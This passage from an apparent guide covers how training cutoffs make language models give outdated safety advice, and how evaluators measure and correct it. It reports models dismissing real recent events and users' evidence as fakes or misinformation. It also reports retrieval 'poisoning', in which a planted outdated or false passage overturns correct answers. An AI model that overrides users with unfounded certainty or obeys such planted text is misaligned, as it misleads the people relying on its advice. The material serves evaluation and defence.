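| When the advice changed | Older model | Newer model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both cutoffs | 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| Between the two cutoffs | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

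The newer model is probably better in general, so it would have gained something on the second row even without newer data. The first row gives an estimate of that general improvement, because both models' training data covered those changes. If the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, the later cutoff accounts for the remaining 40 − 4 = 36 points.

That assumption is doubtful in this example because of a ceiling effect. The older model got 90% of the earlier items right, so it could gain at most 10 points, and a rise of 4 points removed 40% of its errors. If general improvement also removed 40% of the errors on the items between the cutoffs, accuracy there would rise from 40% to 64% without any newer data. Only the remaining 16 points of the gain could then be attributed to the cutoff.

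Many statisticians would compare odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On the earlier items, the odds rose from 9 to about 15.7, a factor of 1.74. Applying the same factor to the other items raises their accuracy from 40% to about 54%, which leaves an effect of 26 points. The same four percentages therefore give an effect of 16, 26 or 36 points, depending on what "improved equally" means. An evaluator should report the range, or at least choose the method before seeing the results.

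The results from Ahmed and colleagues show a severe ceiling effect, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 both getting every settled reversal right. Using those items to measure general improvement would give zero, so the whole 11-point difference on recent reversals would be attributed to newer data, even though Opus 4.5 is also a stronger model from a different company.

The best remedy is to include harder items among the earlier changes, so that the older model scores about 40% on both groups. The evaluator should choose them using a third model or a separate set of runs. If the evaluator instead picked items that the older model got wrong in the test, some would be items it missed by chance, and its score on those would tend to rise on any second attempt.

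It also helps to add items that changed after both models' cutoffs. Neither model can have learned of these changes from an announcement in its training data, so any improvement must come from something else, such as better reasoning or earlier discussion of the change. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) shows why this check is useful. GPT-4o correctly judged about 73% of fact-checking claims from before its cutoff and 80% of those from after it, while GPT-3.5 correctly judged 66% and 80%. The paper suggests that further adjustment with human feedback may have helped. It seems at least as likely that the later claims were easier to judge, or that many were implausible enough to reject without knowing about the event.

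Items that changed close to either cutoff are best left out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, partly because developers may collect feedback data later. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on financial questions didn't reach its low level until June, although OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as 16 February 2026. For a model without search, the release date is a safer upper limit on its knowledge, provided that its system prompt doesn't contain later news.

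Li and colleagues used a similar subtraction to study how well models remember company earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the figures published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those published after its knowledge ended, a fall of 56 points. An older model, Qwen2.5 72B, also did about 9 points worse on the later figures, presumably because they were harder to guess. Subtracting those 9 points leaves a fall of about 47 points to attribute to the boundary in Sol's knowledge.

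The same calculation gave a very different result for Claude Haiku 5.5, with little sign of a cutoff effect. Its recall fell from 40% to 30%, but the older model's score fell almost as much on the same questions (the difference was less than 1 point).

Even a careful comparison needs many items. With 100 items in each group, the 36-point estimate in the invented example would have a margin of error of about 14 points if we treat all the results as separate samples. A security change list with 40 rows might contain only three or four changes between two models' cutoffs, far too few for this comparison. Evaluators would have to pool their lists or settle for the medical results as a guide.

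The method also can't separate the effect of newer data from the effects of other changes the developer made between the two models. For example, the newer model may have been trained on fewer copies of old web pages. Comparing two models that differed only in their training cutoff would show whether the cutoff causes the errors, but developers of commercial models have little reason to build such a pair.

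### When a model calls something new a fake

The cutoff can also make a model distrust things that are real, dismissing an event, product or service as fake because it appeared after the training data ended. In January 2026, WIRED asked several chatbots about the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* recounts. WIRED attributed the error to the model's knowledge cutoff.

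According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT also attributed the user's supposed mistake to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, got the news wrong too, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access to Google's Gemini 3, told the model that the year was 2025. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it answered that he was trying to trick it. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that Karpathy then showed it news articles and images. The model called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the pictures, although the pictures were real. It accepted the date once it had a connection to live information, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept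 the year 2025*.

Giving the model the date doesn't always prevent this. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a conversation in which the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. The model treated that date as an imagined future and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was already on sale, as made up.

The cutoff explains why these models lacked the information, but not why they denied the facts so confidently. A lack of reports can be good evidence that something didn't happen. If US forces had captured a president in 2023, training data up to 2025 would contain thousands of reports of it. But that data would contain no reports of a 2026 capture whether or not it happened. To tell these cases apart, a model has to compare the date of the claimed event with the end of its own training data.

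Models also differ in how often they decline questions they can't answer. Pęzik and colleagues found that after the last drop in each model's accuracy on news questions, Grok 4 declined to answer 77% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. Lacking knowledge of an event can also make a model too likely to accept false claims about it. In *FutureBench*, when a supplied passage contained a planted false answer about an event after the cutoff, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini repeated it more than 91% of the time.

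When a model gives safety advice, wrongly warning people about something new can do as much harm as repeating an outdated rule, even though the warning sounds properly cautious. A model whose data ended in 2021 might have told someone in distress that a poster advertising the 988 crisis line was a hoax. A current model might dismiss a genuine notice about the December 2026 encryption warnings as a scam because its training data doesn't mention them.

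An evaluator can test whether a model mistakes new things for fake ones by mixing real services, products and warnings that appeared after its cutoff with invented ones of the same kind. Suppose the model calls 45 of 50 invented services fake, but also 40 of 50 real new ones. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 80%, a ratio of about 1.1, so its verdict is almost useless for telling fake services from new ones.

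For a closed-book question, the best answer is that the model can't confirm the service is real, that the service may be newer than the training data, and that the user should check through an official website or a known phone number. The evaluator should count such answers separately from "real" and "fake". The evaluator should also measure the false-alarm rate separately from the outdated-answer rate, because a model that calls a new service fake isn't repeating advice that used to be correct.

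## Correcting outdated advice with search, dated sources and retraining

A developer who finds outdated advice in a model's answers will probably try search first, because it takes effect immediately and doesn't require changing the model. But search only helps when the model uses it, and developers usually let the model decide when to search.

### What makes a model search

According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. It answers directly when the request draws on "stable knowledge", such as established facts. OpenAI tells developers that a model with search switched on will typically search for information from after its training cutoff. Google lets Gemini determine whether a search could improve the answer.

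These rules can miss outdated advice because it resembles stable knowledge. A model that learned the 90-day rule as an established fact is unlikely to check it.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) found that words about time in a question can prompt a model to search. They generated 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but on 2 of the 200 general ones. Each model's score was the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it failed to act on the gap in its knowledge. Both models scored about 0.84 when the question contained a year or a word such as "recent", and under 0.6 when it didn't.

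The questions with time words covered different facts from the questions without them, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Both models are small and more than a year old. An evaluator can easily repeat the check on a newer model by asking it each question on the change list with and without the word "currently" and counting how often it searches.

Models also differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 user prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 83% of them and GPT-5.3-chat on 14%. In ChatGPT conversations that users had donated, questions about health triggered searches less often than questions about travel, even though outdated health advice can do more harm.

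Telling a model to search more may have a limited effect. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat's system prompt, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made under the same instructions. So a developer who tells a model to look up all advice on account security should check the logs to confirm that it does. OpenAI's API also has a setting that controls tool use directly.

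Requiring a search for every question would be a mistake, and it makes more sense to require one only for subjects on the change list. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that needless searches add cost and that noisy results can lead a model to attempt a question it would otherwise have rightly declined. In the test by Amani and colleagues, search raised GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5 on the prompts it chose to look up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search on the prompts it chose (3.29 compared with 3.41).

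### Search tools on changed medical guidelines

Guan and colleagues tested whether search helps with advice that has changed. They asked GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 the 721 TempoMed-Bench questions, this time with one of two systems that can look up medical papers. The table shows the share of answers that matched the current guideline.

| Model | No search | With ToolUniverse | With Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
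| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

GPT-5's starting score is higher than the 71% it got in the main test, apparently because it excludes invalid and "I don't know" answers. Removing those answers from the main results gives almost exactly the same score.

Only GPT-5's gain with ToolUniverse is clearly larger than chance would explain. If we treat the results as separate samples, the differences have a margin of error of about 4 points, so GPT-5's drop with Biomni and both of GPT-4.1's changes could be noise. Even the best combination got about 15% of the answers wrong.

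Guan and colleagues describe a failure that they blame on conflicts among the retrieved documents. The system found the right guideline in an archive of medical papers, but a general web search then added other documents and the model answered incorrectly. One case can't show how often this happens, but a controlled experiment suggests that a conflicting document can make a model's answers much worse.

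### How retrieval brings the old advice back

An outdated page can make a model wrongly answer a question it would have answered correctly on its own. Ahmed and colleagues call this stale-document poisoning. They collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each reversal, they prepared a short passage with the old answer and a matching one with the current answer, both drawn from official sources that carry a date.

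They counted a failure only if the model had answered the question correctly without any passage, so they could attribute the error to the passage. The table shows how often an outdated passage overturned a correct medical answer in two small models. There were 53 such answers for Llama and 51 for Qwen.

| How the model received the outdated passage | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| With its year and no instruction | 30% | 37% |
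| Labelled "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| With an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| With both the label and the instruction | 66% | 76% |

The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Companies often give their chatbots a similar instruction to stop them from making up answers. Here the instruction caused 19 more wrong answers in each model and corrected none. A company that adds such an instruction therefore needs to be much more careful about which pages its chatbot can retrieve.

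Larger models were no safer. With the same instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 58 of its 64 correct medical answers. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 in medicine, although it had answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents. It lost a much smaller share in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15). Across the four open models in the main comparison, the share of correct answers lost ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine. The comparison did not cover consumer security, so we don't know where in that range it would fall.

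When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical passages with current ones, six open models each gave the current answer on at least 86 of the 87 questions. The models' weakness was in judging which documents to trust.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary web search. The model saw a single passage with no correction beside it, while a web search for password advice would usually also return some recent pages. The experiment is closer to a company chatbot that searches only the company's own help pages, where one page from 2012 may be the only match.

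OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers restrict a model's web search to a list of domains, and OpenAI also provides a list of every page the model consulted, including those it didn't cite. Restricting search to official sites excludes old blog posts but not old official pages, such as the US government's warning about airport USB ports. OpenAI's option to search only stored copies of pages can also return outdated advice, because a stored copy may predate a correction.

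### Publication dates and end dates

Putting a date on each page might let the model work out which advice is current. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals for which official sources clearly showed when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same old passage twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The model should have followed the old advice on the earlier date, when it was still valid, and switched to the current advice on the later one.

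With dates alone, the two large models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, changed their advice on only 6 and 7 of the 50 items. When the prompt also included when the old advice had stopped applying, they changed it on 47 to 50. The two small models improved much less, so a developer using a small model may need to remove outdated pages before they reach the model.

For a page about monthly password changes, the label "NIST withdrew this advice in June 2017" is much more useful than "published in 2009", because plenty of advice from 2009 still holds. With the first label, the model only has to compare the withdrawal date with today's date.

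Further tests inside the two large models support this explanation. When Ahmed and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the question's date from a prompt where the old advice was valid into one where it had expired, the model's preference moved back toward the old advice. Copying the passage's date instead barely changed the preference. Some of the same components also helped the model compare ordinary dates and numbers.

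Asking a model to judge whether a passage is outdated is less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical passages as superseded, but it also labeled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. When told to follow the outdated passages, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions it could answer correctly without them.

Another option is to sort the search results so that newer pages come first. Ahmed and colleagues scored each page with

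score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity measures how closely the page's text matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the page states that it replaces earlier advice and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a collection runs from 2000 to 2025. A 2009 page recommending monthly password changes has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 9/25, or 0.36, so it scores 0.58. A 2017 correction has a similarity of 0.70, a recency of 0.68 and a replacement score of 1, so it scores 0.79 and ranks first. But if the old page's owner updates the footer every year and the system records the page's date as 2025, the old page's score rises to 0.90 and it ranks above the correction.

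When the dates were correct, this sorting reduced the failure rate by 4.6 to 10 points. The rate covers every question, including those the model would have got wrong without a document.

| Model and subject | Without sorting by date | With sorting by date |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, law | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, law | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 61% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 62% | 53% |

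Even with the sorting, more than half of the answers failed in every case. One likely reason is that this formula gives very little weight to small differences in age. In the invented collection, a page two years newer than another gains only 0.04, which a slightly closer match in wording can outweigh.

The sorting made little difference when the documents had no dates, and the system never selected the current document when the dates were wrong. Dates can also mislead in web search, because Anthropic's tool dates each result by when the site was last updated, which may not be when anyone last reviewed the advice.

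### When the model has the right page

A model may not fully apply a changed recommendation even when it is given the current guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test called ChronoEvo from 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, then asked for updated advice. A model graded each answer on whether it identified the change, was clinically correct and fully applied the revised recommendation.

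| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best on all three measures, but it failed to fully apply about a fifth of the changes even though it recognised them. Typical faults included leaving out a condition, giving the recommendation the wrong strength and applying it to the wrong group of patients.

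The same faults could easily occur with security advice. A model given NIST's current password rules might answer that every password needs at least 15 characters, leaving out the condition that this applies when the password is the only protection. The answer would reflect the change in the rules but would still be wrong for accounts that have other protection.

An incomplete answer isn't always harmful. At least 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's incomplete answers must have been clinically correct, because only 8.4% of all its answers were clinically wrong. Two clinicians examined 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. That sample deliberately overrepresented certain kinds of cases, so these shares don't apply to the whole test.

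Incomplete answers usually don't repeat the old advice. Over 40% of Qwen3 4B's answers were incomplete, but only 5.9% retained outdated content. That figure was about 11% when the new guideline changed a recommendation's strength or extended it to more people, and 3% when it added a new recommendation. Old wording seems more likely to survive when most of the old sentence is still right, as it is after NIST's change from "should not" to "shall not".

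Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3 4B to give the updated evidence priority over the old guidance. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. But the share that fully applied the change rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. They tested the instruction only on this small model, so a larger one might respond differently.

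This instruction is worth adding because it takes almost no effort and reduces the faults that matter most for outdated advice. Shorter source text may help with the missing conditions. Qwen3 4B was less likely to apply a change fully when the new recommendation was long, even after Zeng and colleagues accounted for several other differences. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason for developers to try supplying the relevant row of the change list, with its conditions, instead of a whole guideline.

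### Retraining and preference training

Retraining on newer data can fix errors about changes made after the old cutoff. It is less likely to fix the password rule, because the training data already contains the correction. For that error, the developer would have to change the mix of training data, for example by removing copies of old pages, repeating the corrections or attaching end dates to withdrawn advice. The Pythia comparison suggests that the mix of copies matters, but it covered Wikipedia articles rather than safety advice.

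Preference training is cheaper and more direct. A developer shows the model two answers to the same question, one marked as better, and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely relative to the other. Developers can easily build these pairs from a change list, because each row contains both the current and the old advice.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. They wrote a conflicting, supposedly outdated version of each of 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes. From these pairs they made a test of 4,290 patient scenarios, named ConflictMedQA in the published version, and gave it to seven models.

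Before any correction was applied, GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only about 40% of the altered ones. A test of only the current recommendations would have missed the low rejection rate. However, most of the altered recommendations had probably never been official, so accepting them is evidence that the model is poor at telling current advice from altered advice, rather than that it is repeating old guidelines.

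Retrieval and preference training worked much better together than separately. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model endorsed contradictory pieces of advice. Retrieval alone raised the rate in two small models, from 34% to 40% for Ministral 8B and from 45% to 70% for Llama 3 8B. Preference training alone lowered Llama's rate only slightly, to 43%. With both, the rates fell to 10% for Ministral and 26% for Llama.

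One plausible explanation is that the training taught the models how to use the retrieved text. *HealthContradict* (Zhang et al., 2026) similarly found that language models trained further on biomedical text owed part of their advantage to their ability to use correct documents while resisting incorrect ones. A developer could therefore include outdated pages in the preference training and reward the model for rejecting them.

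A company that builds on someone else's commercial model may not be able to retrain it with DPO. Wu and colleagues couldn't apply DPO to every model they tested, partly because they had no access to the commercial models' weights.

### Editing a single stored fact

Direct editing tries to change one piece of a model's knowledge, such as a helpline number, without retraining the rest. But *MedREK*, a paper on editing medical models, explains that changing a model's parameters often disturbs other knowledge too. It therefore favours keeping the corrections outside the model and fetching the relevant one for each question.

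That approach can fetch the wrong correction when two subjects are similar. For example, it might fetch "don't change passwords on a schedule" when a user asks what to do about a stolen password. If the model applied that correction, it would replace good advice with dangerous advice. Every correction therefore needs to include its conditions from the change list.

A line in the system prompt is usually a better choice for a single urgent correction. A developer can add it the same day, test it and remove it later, as Anthropic did when it told Claude not to recommend the closed eating disorders helpline. But hundreds of such lines would be hard to maintain, and none would reach customers who use the model through the API.

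### Checking that a fix works beyond one phrasing

A model can learn the right answer to one question without using it elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found that models that did well on isolated recommendations did significantly worse when the same advice appeared in a patient's story. A developer who trains a model on "How often should I change my email password?" and tests it on the same sentence would learn little about whether it applies the answer in other contexts.

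The invented figures below illustrate what a better test might find. The developer trains the model on only the direct question and keeps the other three prompts for testing.

| Prompt | Bad answers before the fix | Bad answers after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, used in training | 40% | 0% |
| Same question inside a long story | 40% | 15% |
| "Write a password policy for our firm" | 60% | 55% |
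| "Someone stole my password. Should I change it?" | 0% | 20% |

The fix hardly affected the policy, although it looks like a complete success if judged only by the direct question. It also made the model tell some victims to keep a stolen password, a new fault that is worse than the one the developer set out to fix.

The developer should also keep some whole rows out of training. If the model improves on those rows too, it may have learned something general about replaced advice. If it doesn't, the developer will have to add every future change separately. Training should also include cases where the old advice still applies, so that the model learns both the correction and when it applies.

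### A maintenance routine

Any fix will also become outdated, so somebody has to maintain it. That work starts with a company's own documents. Deleting a withdrawn page is simplest, but the company may need to keep it for audits or for customers with old equipment. If so, the page needs a record of its withdrawal that the retrieval system can read and pass to the model.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
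| Advice on the page | Change passwords every 90 days |
| Valid until | June 2017 |
| Replaced by | Change them on evidence of compromise |
| Source | NIST |
| Still holds if | A contract or regulator demands a schedule |
| Owner | Head of customer security |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 |

A blank "valid until" field should mean only that nobody has recorded an end date. Otherwise, a model may treat the blank as proof that the advice is current, as Shah and colleagues found with incomplete records in their experiment.

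The company can't edit other people's websites, but it can check retrieved pages against the change list and attach the same record to any that match before passing them to the model. The matching works the same way as in live detection of outdated answers.

Each row in the change list needs an owner who checks the source and is allowed to change the entry. "The security team" is a poor choice because everyone may assume that someone else has looked. How often to check depends on the row. A monthly check would suit a crisis line, and an annual one would suit password length. The owner should also subscribe to the authority's announcements so that changes don't have to wait for the next check.

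When official advice changes, the evaluator retests the affected row, its related rows and the control items. The evaluator retests the whole list after a change to the system prompt or search settings, and after a new model release, because training that improves most answers can still make some worse. Some model names refer to whatever version the provider currently offers, so the evaluator should use a fixed version where possible and otherwise retest on a schedule.

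The retest should cover the model alone, the product with normal search, and the product with an outdated page planted among the results, to see whether one such page can overturn a correct answer. A list of 40 rows with five wordings each and ten runs per wording produces 2,000 answers. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and expects one to three searches for a simple fact, so the searches for one full test would cost $20 to $60, plus the cost of processing the text.

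Finally, the developer has to decide when an answer should send the user to a live official source. Including a link in every answer would waste people's time and probably teach them to ignore the links. The decision should depend on how quickly the advice changes and what could happen if it is wrong.

| Situation | Suitable answer |
|---|---|
| Settled advice, such as the password rule | Give the advice directly |
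| A service that may close or change its number | Give the number the owner last confirmed and link to the operator |
| Official advice that is changing now, such as the move to post-quantum encryption | Give the latest known advice with its date and link to the authority |
| Advice that depends on the country | Ask where the user is, or name the country the answer applies to |
| An emergency in progress, such as choking | Give the steps and the emergency number immediately |

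In an emergency, the model should give the instructions, not just a link, because the user has no time to read another page. The developer should put the current steps in the system prompt or another source the model can use without a web search.

The links and phone numbers should come from the change list instead of the model's memory, which can produce useless contact details like the email addresses Prakash and colleagues found. The owner should open each link and confirm each number during the regular check, since an official page can move even when its advice stays the same.
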